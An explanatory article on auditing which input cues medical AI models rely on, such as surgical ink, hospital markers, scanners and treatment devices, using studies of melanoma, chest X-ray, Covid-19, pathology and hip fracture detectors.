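# How to audit which inputs an AI model depends on before it is used in a new setting

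## What it means for a model to depend on an input

Researchers photographed the same 130 moles with and without the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin, then tested a melanoma detector approved for the European market on both sets of pictures. The detector raised false alarms on 58 of the 107 benign moles when they were marked with ink, up from 17 without it.

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), the study behind these figures, suggests a cause: many of the melanomas in the detector's training images may have had ink around them. A machine-learning model of this kind is a formula with many adjustable settings, which developers tune on past examples until its answers match the known ones. Anything in the examples that helps predict the answer can end up in the formula, whether or not it has to do with the disease. A *cue*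 is any feature of the input or its surroundings that a model could use in this way, such as ink, a scanner's mark, the time stamp on a blood test, or the punctuation of a prompt. A model's *dependence* on a cue is how much its output or accuracy changes when someone removes the cue, alters it, or breaks its link with the outcome. Auditing a model's inputs means measuring these dependences before the model moves to a new hospital, company, or software system.

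An auditor needs to find out whether a cue is present in the inputs, whether the model uses it, and whether it will differ in the new setting, either in how often it appears or in what it is associated with. A cue poses a deployment risk only if all three are true. The ink was present and the detector's scores rose when it appeared, but it poses no risk at a clinic whose staff never mark moles before photographing them. A hospital's mark on an X-ray can also be present and vary between hospitals without doing harm, as long as the model ignores it. One well-known pneumonia detector did use the mark.

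### Putting a number on dependence

The basic measure is a subtraction:

dependence = performance on the original inputs − performance with the cue altered

The measured dependence varies a good deal with the performance measure. When the ink was added, specificity, the share of benign moles that the detector correctly passed, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%, a dependence of 38.3 percentage points. Sensitivity, the share of melanomas that it caught, rose from 95.7% to 100%, but the study included only 23 melanomas, so this is a gain of one case. AUC, the figure most often reported in medical AI papers, fell only from 0.969 to 0.922.

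AUC (area under the curve, which some papers write AUROC) is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If two sick patients score 70 and 40 and two healthy patients score 50 and 20, the sick patient scores higher in three of the four possible sick-healthy pairs (all but 40 against 50), so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0. A clinic that calls in everyone who scores above 60 would call in one sick patient. If some cue at a new site adds 25 points to every score, the sick patients score 95 and 65 and the healthy patients 75 and 45. The order and the AUC stay the same, but the clinic now calls in both sick patients and one healthy one. As Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) note in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, AUC doesn't take the decision threshold into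 account. It can therefore barely change while the decisions change, and something similar happened with the moles.

Averages can also hide a dependence when errors cancel. Say a model gets 80 of 100 cases right, and altering a cue turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. Accuracy is still 80% and the subtraction gives zero, yet 20 people received a different answer because of the cue. So an audit also needs a per-case measure, the share of outputs that change, which here is 20%. (Language models often vary their answers from run to run anyway, so for them the comparison has to be with how many outputs change on a plain repeat.)

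Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give the idea a formal shape under the name *model reliance*. Take a finished model and a set of cases. For every pair of cases, combine the cue from one with everything else from the other, the true outcome included, and record the model's loss, a number that grows with its errors. Across all these pairs the cue keeps its usual spread of values but carries no information about the outcome. Then:

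model reliance = average loss with the cue switched ÷ average loss on the original cases

A value of 2 means that scrambling the cue doubles the loss, and a value of 1 means the model does not rely on the cue. The value can fall below 1, for instance when a model treats a cue as a sign of disease in data where it is a sign of health. A hundred cases give 9,900 ordered pairs. When there are too many pairs to compute, the auditor can split the cases into two halves and exchange the cue between them.

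Fisher and colleagues note that reliance can be measured equally well as a difference instead of a ratio. The difference is often more useful for deployment. A model whose error rate rises from 1% to 2% and a model whose error rate rises from 10% to 20% both have a reliance of 2 when it is measured as a ratio, but the second makes ten times as many extra mistakes.

The definition applies to one finished model. A common alternative is to train another model without the cue and compare the two. Fisher and colleagues call this *algorithm reliance* because it describes the training procedure rather than either model by itself. The retrained model may have replaced the cue with a substitute that the original never used. Fisher and colleagues also show that models of nearly equal accuracy can rely on the same cue to very different degrees, so an audit does not carry over to a supplier's next version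 just because its accuracy is similar. When nobody outside the company can inspect the product, the range of reliance among all well-performing models of a given type can still be informative. Fisher's team used this range to study COMPAS, a proprietary score that estimates the risk of reoffending, and concluded that race and sex were probably not its dominant factors. That conclusion assumes that the models they searched include one that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

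### The kinds of test

A *decoding test* trains a small classifier to predict the cue from the input, or from the numbers that the model computes internally. Success shows that the cue is available, but people often take it to show that the model uses the cue. Glocker and colleagues call a positive result necessary but not sufficient for use. For example, the features that separate blue shapes from orange ones may also separate circles from crosses, even if shape plays no part in the colour decision. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports recovering grammatical properties from language models that could not have been using them for their task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internals, adds that failure does not quite prove the cue is absent, because the classifier may be too simple to find it.

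Information can be available in a model without the model using it much. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example, using 230,697 X-rays from one hospital and six image models. A patient's sex could be decoded with an AUC of 0.942, but removing that information lowered the AUC for detecting chest findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to decode, at 0.774, but removing it lowered the AUC for findings by 0.018, the most of any of the 24 characteristics tested. The removal was incomplete, since a more flexible classifier could still recover sex afterwards, but a stronger form of erasure, run on five of the characteristics, left the ranking unchanged. The models depended more on characteristics that were more strongly associated with the finding in the hospital's records, and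 this association accounted for about half of the variation in dependence. An auditor could therefore start with the cues most strongly associated with the finding, at least for inpatients like these.

A *removal test* deletes or masks a cue and measures the change in the model's output. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with medical exam questions in which the right option was noticeably longer than the wrong ones. They edited 306 questions so that length no longer indicated the answer, kept the medical content and the correct answer the same, and ran each version 20 times per model. Accuracy fell by 6.58 points. The models chose the edited wrong options more often and the unedited wrong options less often, so it is unlikely that the questions had just become harder overall. Without a check like this, an auditor cannot tell whether the output changed because the cue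 was gone or because the edit damaged the input in some other way.

A *swap test* exchanges a cue between two cases and leaves all else unchanged, so the cue takes only values that occur in real data. It shows in which direction the cue changes the output. It works badly when the cue is hard to separate from the rest of the input, as age is in an X-ray. Image-editing models now allow a related test. *RoentMod* adds one disease to a normal chest X-ray, and its developers found that existing detectors also gave higher predictions for other diseases on the edited images than on the originals.

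A *matched test set* keeps the inputs unchanged but selects cases so that the cue is equally common among positives and negatives, and so no longer helps the model tell them apart. If accuracy drops, the cue was probably contributing, although the selected cases may be harder for other reasons. Matching is only possible for cues that were recorded. It can also show that a suspicious result probably doesn't come from the model. Glocker and colleagues tested a detector with a threshold that should have given a 20% false-positive rate for the label "no finding", but the rate among Black patients was 23%. After they resampled the test set to even out race, age and disease rates, the rate among Black patients was 20%, which suggested that the make-up of the original test set had caused the difference.

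*Attribution methods* estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output, often as a heat map over an image. They are the most popular of these tools but provide the weakest evidence of dependence. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested several explanation methods on models trained to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Heat maps could confirm a visible cue that the user already suspected, but they did poorly with the blur and sometimes highlighted a cue in models that did not rely on it. In a study with 200 participants, no method helped people who had not been told what to look for. The heat maps in the mole study did highlight the ink, but the researchers had added the ink themselves. A heat map also cannot show a cue that is absent from the image. In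 *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier that had learned to rely on an artificial patch misclassified a sheep in a picture without the patch, and the heat map highlighted the sheep.

### Two traps in altering inputs

Deleting or shuffling a cue can create an input unlike anything in the training data, and the model's answer to such an input may be poor evidence of how it behaves in use. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that takes both sex and pregnancy as inputs. If pregnancy is shuffled among the patients, half of the pregnant ones will be men. In a simulation, they gave two of ten features a correlation of 0.9. Shuffling then ranked both above three other features with the same true weight, because the models were making predictions for combinations of values they had never been fitted to.

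The mole study contains a milder case. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the pictures, specificity rose from 45.8% to 97.2%, well above the 84.1% for moles that had no ink on them. Cropping evidently changed something besides the ink, perhaps by removing surrounding skin, so the gain does not cleanly measure the ink's effect. A clean measure comes from comparing photographs of the same mole with and without ink.

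The statistical remedies also have drawbacks. Shuffling a cue only among similar cases avoids creating most of the impossible patients, but *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that it can badly understate the importance of correlated cues. Hooker and Mentch favour retraining without the cue, but by Fisher and colleagues' argument, this no longer measures the original model. That argument seems decisive for someone auditing a finished product, which leaves realistic alterations to the inputs, as close as possible to the change the new site will bring.

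The other trap is redundancy. Imagine 20 X-rays, ten from sick patients and ten from healthy ones. Every sick patient's image has both a stamp in the corner and a dark border, and no healthy patient's image has either. A model that reports disease whenever it detects the stamp or the border gets the following results:

| Alteration | Correct answers | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 | – |
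| Delete the stamp | 20 of 20 | 0 points |
| Delete the border | 20 of 20 | 0 points |
| Delete both | 10 of 20 | 50 points |

Both cues look harmless when removed one at a time, although the model uses nothing else, because either one is enough for it to call a patient sick. Adding the stamp to the healthy patients' images would have exposed the problem, since the model would then call all 20 patients sick. If the model had required both cues, removing one would have exposed the problem and adding one would not. It therefore helps to test both adding and removing each cue, and to remove suspected cues together as well as one at a time.

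Removing inputs one at a time can understate how much a model depends on them together. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) describes a program that picks the best of several answers from a language model. On a set of mathematics problems, removing either of two input features alone made almost no difference, but removing both lowered performance by 5.7%. The same thing happens among a model's internal parts. In the small language model GPT-2, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that disabling the three main components for one task lowered the model's margin in favour of the right answer by only 0.28, because backup components took over. Disabling the backups too lowered it by 1.30. The losses from separate removals can also add up to too much. When Kim and colleagues removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together, the loss was about 44% smaller than the sum of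 the three separate losses, because the three overlap in the image and each separate removal also took out some of what they share.

### Shortcuts and inputs that are merely missing

None of these tests can show whether a model ought to depend on a cue, so somebody who knows the field has to decide. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions such as real use. By extension, a single cue is a *shortcut* if it predicts the right answer in the development data but is not part of what the model is meant to judge. Whether a cue is a shortcut therefore depends on the task. Wang and colleagues point out that a chest tube in an X-ray may be what a question is about, or may give away a diagnosis that the model should have reached from the lungs.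 Patient characteristics are harder to classify because some of them may be causally linked with the disease, as Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) observe in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*.

A model that predicts kidney failure might lose eight points of accuracy when an auditor blanks out creatinine, a standard blood measure of kidney function. Another model might lose the same eight points when the auditor blanks out the name of the ward. Creatinine is a legitimate input, and a clinic that does not measure it can start to, or can ask for a model built without it. Supplying the ward name at the new site would not restore the other model's accuracy and could lower it further, because a ward with the same name there may treat quite different patients.

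## Chest X-ray detectors that recognised the hospital

The pneumonia detector that used a hospital's mark received only the X-ray as input, which was enough to identify the hospital. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a detector trained at one hospital would work at another, which as far as they knew nobody had done for X-rays. They gathered 158,323 frontal chest images from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from an Indiana University network.

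At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Part of this gap reflected a real difference in how many patients had pneumonia. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while every Indiana patient was an outpatient. Differences in labelling probably contributed too. The program that turned Mount Sinai's written reports into labels counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist raised it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two.

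The researchers trained the same kind of neural network on images from NIH, on images from Mount Sinai, and on both together, and set aside a fifth of the patients at each hospital for testing. No Indiana image went into the training of these detectors, so Indiana served for *external validation*, which means testing a model on data from a place that supplied none of its training data. These are the AUCs:

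| Trained at | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The table compares each detector's score where it was trained with its score elsewhere, giving five comparisons, and the drop was statistically significant in three. The detectors trained at NIH and Mount Sinai each did worse at the other hospital, and the jointly trained detector fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana. The two single-hospital detectors also scored a little lower in Indiana than at home, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few for a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH detector there ran from 0.644 to 0.807, so its score could have fallen by about 0.10 or risen by about 0.05.

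In the bottom row, the joint detector scored higher on the NIH and Mount Sinai images combined (0.931) than on the same NIH images (0.733) or Mount Sinai images (0.805) separately.

### How the hospital alone can score 0.86

Suppose a program ignores the X-ray and gives every Mount Sinai image a score of 1 and every NIH image a score of 0. In the pairwise comparisons that make up the AUC, a tie counts as half a success. If the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, the program puts them in the right order. If it is the other way round, the order is wrong, and if both come from the same hospital they tie. Write *a* for the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and *b* for the share of healthy images that do. Then:

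AUC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = 0.5 + (a − b) ÷ 2

The test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At each hospital's overall pneumonia rate, about 2,872 of the Mount Sinai images and 266 of the NIH images would show pneumonia, so *a* is 2,872 out of 3,138, or 91.5%. That leaves 5,516 healthy images from Mount Sinai and 21,796 from NIH, so *b* is 20.2%. The formula gives 0.5 + (0.915 − 0.202) ÷ 2, or about 0.857.

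Zech and colleagues reported 0.861 for a program of this kind, in a comparison they added after outside review. The small difference probably comes from rounding in the rates. The detectors' accuracy, sensitivity and specificity at Mount Sinai imply that about 35.8% of the test images there showed pneumonia, slightly more than in the full collection, which is enough to account for the difference.

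The same counts explain why the pooled AUC in the bottom row is higher than the AUC at either hospital. About 73% of the pairs in the pooled test set match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it. For the pooled AUC to reach 0.931 when the AUCs within the two hospitals were 0.733 and 0.805, the detector must have ordered the pairs that cross hospitals correctly about 98% of the time. An auditor can do this calculation without access to the model, given the case counts and the AUC at each hospital. If a supplier reports only a pooled AUC, the auditor should ask for both.

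Some of those easy pairs may not involve a shortcut. The detector trained only at Mount Sinai could not have learned that NIH images rarely show pneumonia, but it too scored higher on the pooled set (0.862) than at either hospital. Mount Sinai's inpatients may have looked sicker than the people X-rayed at NIH. Either way, the pooled figure overstates what a doctor would gain, because a doctor at one hospital never has to choose between its inpatients and another hospital's outpatients.

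A milder version of this can occur within a single hospital. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, used discharge summaries written before each X-ray to estimate how likely the patient was to have a given finding. Models tended to score lower among patients who were more likely to have the finding. A test set that mixes high-risk and low-risk patients can therefore hide weak performance in the high-risk group.

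### From recognising the hospital to using it

Zech and colleagues ran a decoding test by training a separate network to identify which hospital source an X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 737 of 771 Indiana images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, since hospitals use different tokens.

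Within Mount Sinai, the network also correctly sorted all 6,254 portable test images into those from inpatient wards and those from the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the network could also use the department to predict pneumonia. The researchers later learned that the wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, and that the hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with the colours inverted, so that air looked white. They noticed this only when they went through the images by hand. A detector trained and used at a single hospital could therefore still rely on this kind of shortcut, and a change of scanner supplier could matter as much as a change of hospital.

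None of this proves that the pneumonia detector used the hospital, because an image model can contain information that makes almost no difference to its diagnoses, as with patients' sex in the study by Kim's team. To test whether the detector relied on the hospital, Zech and colleagues varied how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. They assembled five training collections, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, and divided the pneumonia cases between the hospitals differently in each. Overall, 5% of the patients in each collection had pneumonia, and men and women had it equally often. In the table below, the AUCs for the hospital alone come from the formula above, and the other AUCs are the detectors' own.

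| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC from the hospital alone | Detector, both hospitals pooled | Detector, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

This is much better evidence that the detectors used the hospital than the decoding test was. The tokens, scanners and image formats were the same in all five collections, so a network could have recognised the hospital equally well in each. Yet the pooled score rose from 0.739 to as much as 0.899 as the link between hospital and pneumonia grew stronger, when it should have changed little if the detectors had not used the hospital. The gain did not carry over to Indiana, where the hospital cue was no help. When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the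 detector scored about the same on the pooled test and at Indiana. The natural ratio between the hospitals' rates, about 28 to 1, lies between those of the 9-to-1 and 99-to-1 collections, so the original joint detector probably relied on the hospital too.

Each row is a newly trained detector, so the experiment shows what this training method does with a hospital cue and gives only indirect evidence of what the original detector did. A swap test, such as exchanging the metal tokens between images, would have tested the original detector directly. The fall in Indiana is also less certain than the rise in the pooled score. The intervals there overlap because there were only 39 cases, with a range of 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced detector and 0.552 to 0.730 for the worst one.

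*Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays (2020)* found the same pattern with patients' age, which networks could read from an X-ray with an AUC of 0.90. A heart failure detector trained on images in which the disease was skewed towards older patients generalised poorly, with an AUC of 0.66. A simple form of transfer learning, in which developers reuse a network first trained for another task, raised this to 0.84 without removing the age cue from the images.

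Pooling the hospitals may well have improved the detector, despite the fall from 0.931 to 0.815. In Indiana, the joint detector scored highest of the three in the first table, and 0.815 was also higher than its score within either training hospital. The problem was the estimate of 0.931, because someone who bought the detector on the strength of it would have expected far more than the detector could deliver.

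The practical consequences look worse than the AUCs. For each test set, Zech and colleagues chose a threshold that caught at least 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening service might, which in Indiana meant 38 of the 39. The joint detector then correctly cleared only 23.0% of the X-rays without pneumonia. The Mount Sinai detector cleared 9.0%, which amounts to about 3,400 false alarms in 3,768 images. These results also benefited from a threshold set using Indiana's own labelled cases. A hospital that used the threshold from Mount Sinai would not have had that advantage, which is one reason for the rules on local testing in a later section.

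### Covid-19 and the worst case

In 2020 researchers built thousands of models to detect Covid-19 in chest images. There were few X-rays of the new disease, so developers often took positive images from one source and negative images from another. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where two doctoral students were auditing such models, calls this worst-case confounding. In the formula above, *a* is then 1 and *b* is 0, so a model can reach a perfect AUC of 1.0 (0.5 + ½) by recognising the source alone, without learning anything about the disease.

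*Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images (2021)* used 655 X-rays of Covid-19 patients and 1,069 of patients with other kinds of pneumonia. The X-rays in the second group were all taken before Covid-19 emerged, so anything that dates an image, such as a new scanner or a change in how a hospital compresses its files, could help a model tell the two groups apart.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) carried out the best-known audit of these detectors in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Developers had mostly published instructions for building their models, not the trained models, and the same instructions can produce different models because training involves chance. The team therefore built a model representative of dozens of published ones and varied it to produce hundreds of models, which they tested on thousands of X-rays,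 according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

The models did worse on X-rays from datasets they had not trained on. Differences in image quality, the mix of patients or the standard of labelling could each explain the drop, so the team altered images to find the cause.

In one test, the researchers took pairs of X-rays, one positive for Covid-19 and one negative, and swapped the written text on them. The models' performance depended on which text an image carried. Since a laterality label or a line of scanner text has no bearing on whether a patient has Covid-19, this is direct evidence that the models used the text as a shortcut. But a swap test works only for a cue that someone has already thought of.

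The other method did not require the researchers to guess in advance which features the detectors used. They trained a *generative* network, one that produces images, to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. They then examined what it had changed and fed the altered images back into the detectors, which typically gave the opposite answer. DeGrave, quoted by Physics World, concluded that the detectors had been using the features the network changed.

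That inference holds for the changes taken together. If the network alters a text marker, the image borders and the lungs all at once, a flipped answer does not show which of the three changes mattered. The method is best used to list features the model may depend on, which swap tests can then check individually. Its great advantage over masking is that it can alter features spread across the whole image, such as brightness or the patient's position.

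The results changed little with the type of network but a lot with the data, so DeGrave's team recommended that every institution in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. This brings *a* and *b* in the formula closer together, but the source still helps prediction unless they are equal.

Auditors can check a dataset for some of these problems before anyone trains a detector on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each pick up one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If one of these classifiers can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, had shortcuts in sharpness and contrast, while three collections curated by medical professionals had neither. A clean result covers only the shortcuts that someone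 has built a classifier for, so metal tokens or patient position would need separate checks.

It is unclear how much harm these detectors did. Imaging Technology News reports evidence that multiple hospitals had installed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, though possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent because doctors mostly relied on laboratory tests.

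### A shortcut that works at the next hospital too

External validation would have exposed the reliance on Mount Sinai's tokens, because Indiana's were different, but it may miss a cue that means the same thing in both places. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) note in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* that the Covid-19 detectors had learned to use the position in which patients were scanned, and that DeGrave's team considered external data insufficient to establish that a model is reliable. Hospitals in many countries X-ray their sickest patients in bed, so a detector that treats a bedside X-ray as a sign of disease may do well at many hospitals. Zech and colleagues had similarly pointed out, when discussing portable scanners, that a model that exploits common medical practice may generalise well and still be of little clinical use.

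Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues put numbers on a case of this kind. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, and doctors often treat it by inserting a drain into the chest. The drain is visible on later X-rays, so it predicts the diagnosis, but only because somebody has already made it. The researchers trained detectors on X-rays from Stanford and tested them at Stanford and at NIH. Each test used 300 images with a collapsed lung and 300 without, and they varied how many of the collapsed lungs had a drain. For detectors trained on 24,000 images, the average AUCs were:

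| Collapsed lungs with a drain | Stanford | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None | 0.767 | 0.655 |

At NIH, the detector scored 0.655 on untreated patients, the ones a detector might help. A buyer who tested it only on NIH images in which every collapsed lung had been treated would miss this. The buyer would get 0.811, compare it with the developer's reported 0.810 from Stanford, and conclude that the detector works as well at NIH. The gap between treated and untreated patients was nearly twice as large at NIH (15.6 points) as at Stanford (8.0), so the shortcut mattered more after the move.

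These figures do not completely isolate the effect of the drain. Patients with drains may have had larger collapses that were easier to see, in which case a detector that did not use drains would also have done better on them. Editing the drain out of the images would separate the two explanations. Whatever the reason, a buyer can tell from these figures that the detector is weak on images without a drain.

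External validation catches cues that differ between the old site and the new one, which are the most urgent cues for someone moving a model to a particular hospital. But a good score can mean either that the model detects the disease or that the test hospital shares the shortcut. A test in which the cue no longer predicts the answer can distinguish these two cases. The next section describes such a test, which matched hip fracture patients on how their hospital had handled them.

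### What the heat maps showed

Both teams also used heat maps (or saliency maps), which were useful for finding objects. Zech and colleagues' maps showed that the network that identified the hospital had learned to detect the metal tokens. Some of the maps for the Covid-19 detectors highlighted text, arrows and the corners of the image, which DeGrave's team could then swap between images.

But covering the tokens may not solve the problem, even though a map of them could lead an auditor to think so. When Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 35.7 regions per image were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The tokens stood out only after the researchers subtracted the average contribution of all the regions. The 35.7 figure somewhat exaggerates how widely the evidence was spread, since in this type of network the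 values for one region also depend on its surroundings, but the evidence was not confined to the corners. This is another example of the redundancy trap, because a network could still identify the hospital with the token masked, using traces that the scanner or image compression had left everywhere else.

Other heat maps of the Covid-19 detectors highlighted the lungs, but this doesn't show that the detectors had found signs of infection. A detector that uses the contrast or sharpness of an image can pick it up in the lungs as well as anywhere else, and its map would look the same as one from a detector that had found infection. Inverted colours and patient position are similarly hard to identify from a heat map, because the map marks locations and these cues affect the whole image. A swap test is therefore worth running whether a map highlights text or the lungs.

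### Hospital and scanner in newer imaging models

The detectors described so far date from 2018 to 2022, and developers now often work differently. They start from a *foundation model*, a large network that someone else has trained on a broad collection of images. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, and the developer trains a small classifier to recognise a particular disease from those numbers. If the hospital can be identified from the numbers, every classifier trained on them could use that information.

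The numbers that AI models compute from chest X-rays do carry information about the scanner and the institution. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested 18 public models on 20,000 chest X-rays from American hospitals. A simple classifier using the models' numbers identified the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, for 85.7% of images, whereas always guessing the most common manufacturer would have been right for 31.9%. It identified the institution, out of 37, for 46.6% of images, against 20.3% for always guessing the most common one. That is well short of the near-perfect recognition in 2018, but 37 institutions are harder to tell apart than three.

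It is less clear whether this harms diagnosis. In the same study, the researchers trained classifiers for chest findings on images from a Boston hospital and tested them on five other collections. The classifiers used each image's similarity to a fixed set of reference X-rays, a simplified input that still contained some information about the scanner and the institution. AUC fell by 0.077 on images from Stanford, by 0.040 on images from NIH and by 0.151 on X-rays of Vietnamese children. It did not change significantly on a Spanish collection or on one of Vietnamese adults. Children's chests differ from adults' in ways unrelated to scanners, so the largest drop is weak evidence of a site shortcut.

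A more direct approach is to remove the signature and see whether diagnosis at another site improves. Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, tried this with a small network trained on unlabelled images from NIH and Stanford. A classifier could tell the two sources apart with 98.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Adding a training penalty for making the source recognisable lowered this to 85.0%. On images from a pneumonia-detection contest, the average AUC fell from 0.780 to 0.724, and results varied much more between training runs. The AUC rose on a set of Stanford images, but that set had only eight cases of pneumonia. The study shows that lowering the classifier's accuracy is no substitute for measuring diagnosis. It cannot show that removing site information is useless, because it used only three runs and the signature remained easy to detect.

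The evidence of harm is stronger in pathology, where specialists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue. Laboratories stain the slices with dyes and scan them, and both steps affect how the image looks. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) tested 20 models on 20,400 small images of tumour and normal tissue. The medical centre an image came from could be identified from every model, with 91% to 100% accuracy. Accuracy was 91% even for a model trained on ordinary photographs, so the centre's signature is evidently strong in the images themselves and not something pathology models pick up in training.

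Since all the models encoded the centre, Grisi and colleagues tested whether tissue type or centre had more influence on which images a model treated as similar. For each image, they compared the most similar images of the same tissue type from other centres with the most similar images of the other tissue type from the same centre. In 13 of the 20 models, the same-tissue images were closer for most images. The same-centre images were closer for 9.2% of images in the best model and 99.3% in the worst. The worst model could still tell tumour from normal tissue with 97% accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the difference.

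Models from which the centre was easier to decode tended to do worse on this measure, with a rank correlation of −0.94. This need not conflict with the finding by Kim's team that being able to decode a cue is weak evidence that a model uses it, because Kim's team compared different cues within the same models, while this study compared the same cue across different models. Part of the correlation is to be expected, because the decoding test and the new measure both depend on which images lie close together. More importantly, models that did better on the measure also lost less accuracy when the researchers gave their classifiers a shortcut to learn.

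Other pathology studies found similar results. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduced a robustness index that compares how far tissue and centre determine which images a model treats as similar. Only one of the ten models it covered grouped images more by cancer type than by centre. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarises this work, the models' mistakes were systematic and came from confusion with other images from the same centre. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 20 models, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that none was fully robust. Standardising the stain colours and statistically correcting the models' numerical outputs did not eliminate the loss of performance between centres, even when the two methods were combined.

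Reducing a signature can still help. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive (2025)* found that five models tended to group slides by scanner, even when several scanners had scanned the same specimen. After an added training step, the models' output varied less between scanners, and the AUC for a clinical prediction about EGFR, a gene involved in some cancers, improved for all five. The opposite happened with the chest X-rays. One possible reason is that repeated scans of one specimen show exactly what the scanner changes, while two hospitals' X-rays also differ in their patients. If so, a method that makes the hospitals look alike may also erase signs of disease.

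A hospital can choose the cases on which it trains the final classifier. If most of the malignant slides come from one laboratory and most of the benign ones from another, the classifier can improve its training accuracy by recognising the laboratory, just as the pneumonia detector trained at NIH and Mount Sinai could by recognising the hospital. A foundation model that preserves the laboratory's signature makes this easy. Including more varied cases in the training set may partly prevent it. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours that varied the stains and scanners, found several foundation models encouragingly robust, particularly when the training set included a small number of slides with different staining.

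## A hip fracture detector tested on matched patients

A patient who has fallen and cannot stand may get an urgent X-ray in the emergency department, while someone with a long-standing ache waits for an outpatient appointment on a different machine. The urgency of the order and the choice of machine can therefore help predict a broken hip before anyone looks at the bone. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) measured, without editing any images, how far a fracture detector relied on such cues.

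The study used 23,602 hip X-rays of 9,024 patients from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, and only 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. Each X-ray came with five patient traits (age, sex, body mass index, whether the request mentioned pain, and whether it mentioned a recent fall) and 14 *hospital process variables*, which describe how the hospital handled the patient. These included the department, the scanner, the technician, the date, the priority of the order and the wait between order and image.

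The team built the detector by using a network trained on everyday photographs to turn each X-ray into 2,048 numbers, condensing these to ten, and training a simple classifier on the ten. They then ran decoding tests by training the same kind of classifier to predict each of the 19 other variables, and every classifier did better than guessing. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for whether the order was marked as a priority, compared with 0.78 for fracture. The order's priority was therefore about as easy to predict from the image as the fracture.

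The condensing step probably made the detector worse at finding fractures, since the scanner model was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers. The team had also shrunk the images to 299 by 299 pixels beforehand, which can erase a thin fracture line. They wanted to compare many models quickly rather than build a good detector, so this one isn't typical of the best.

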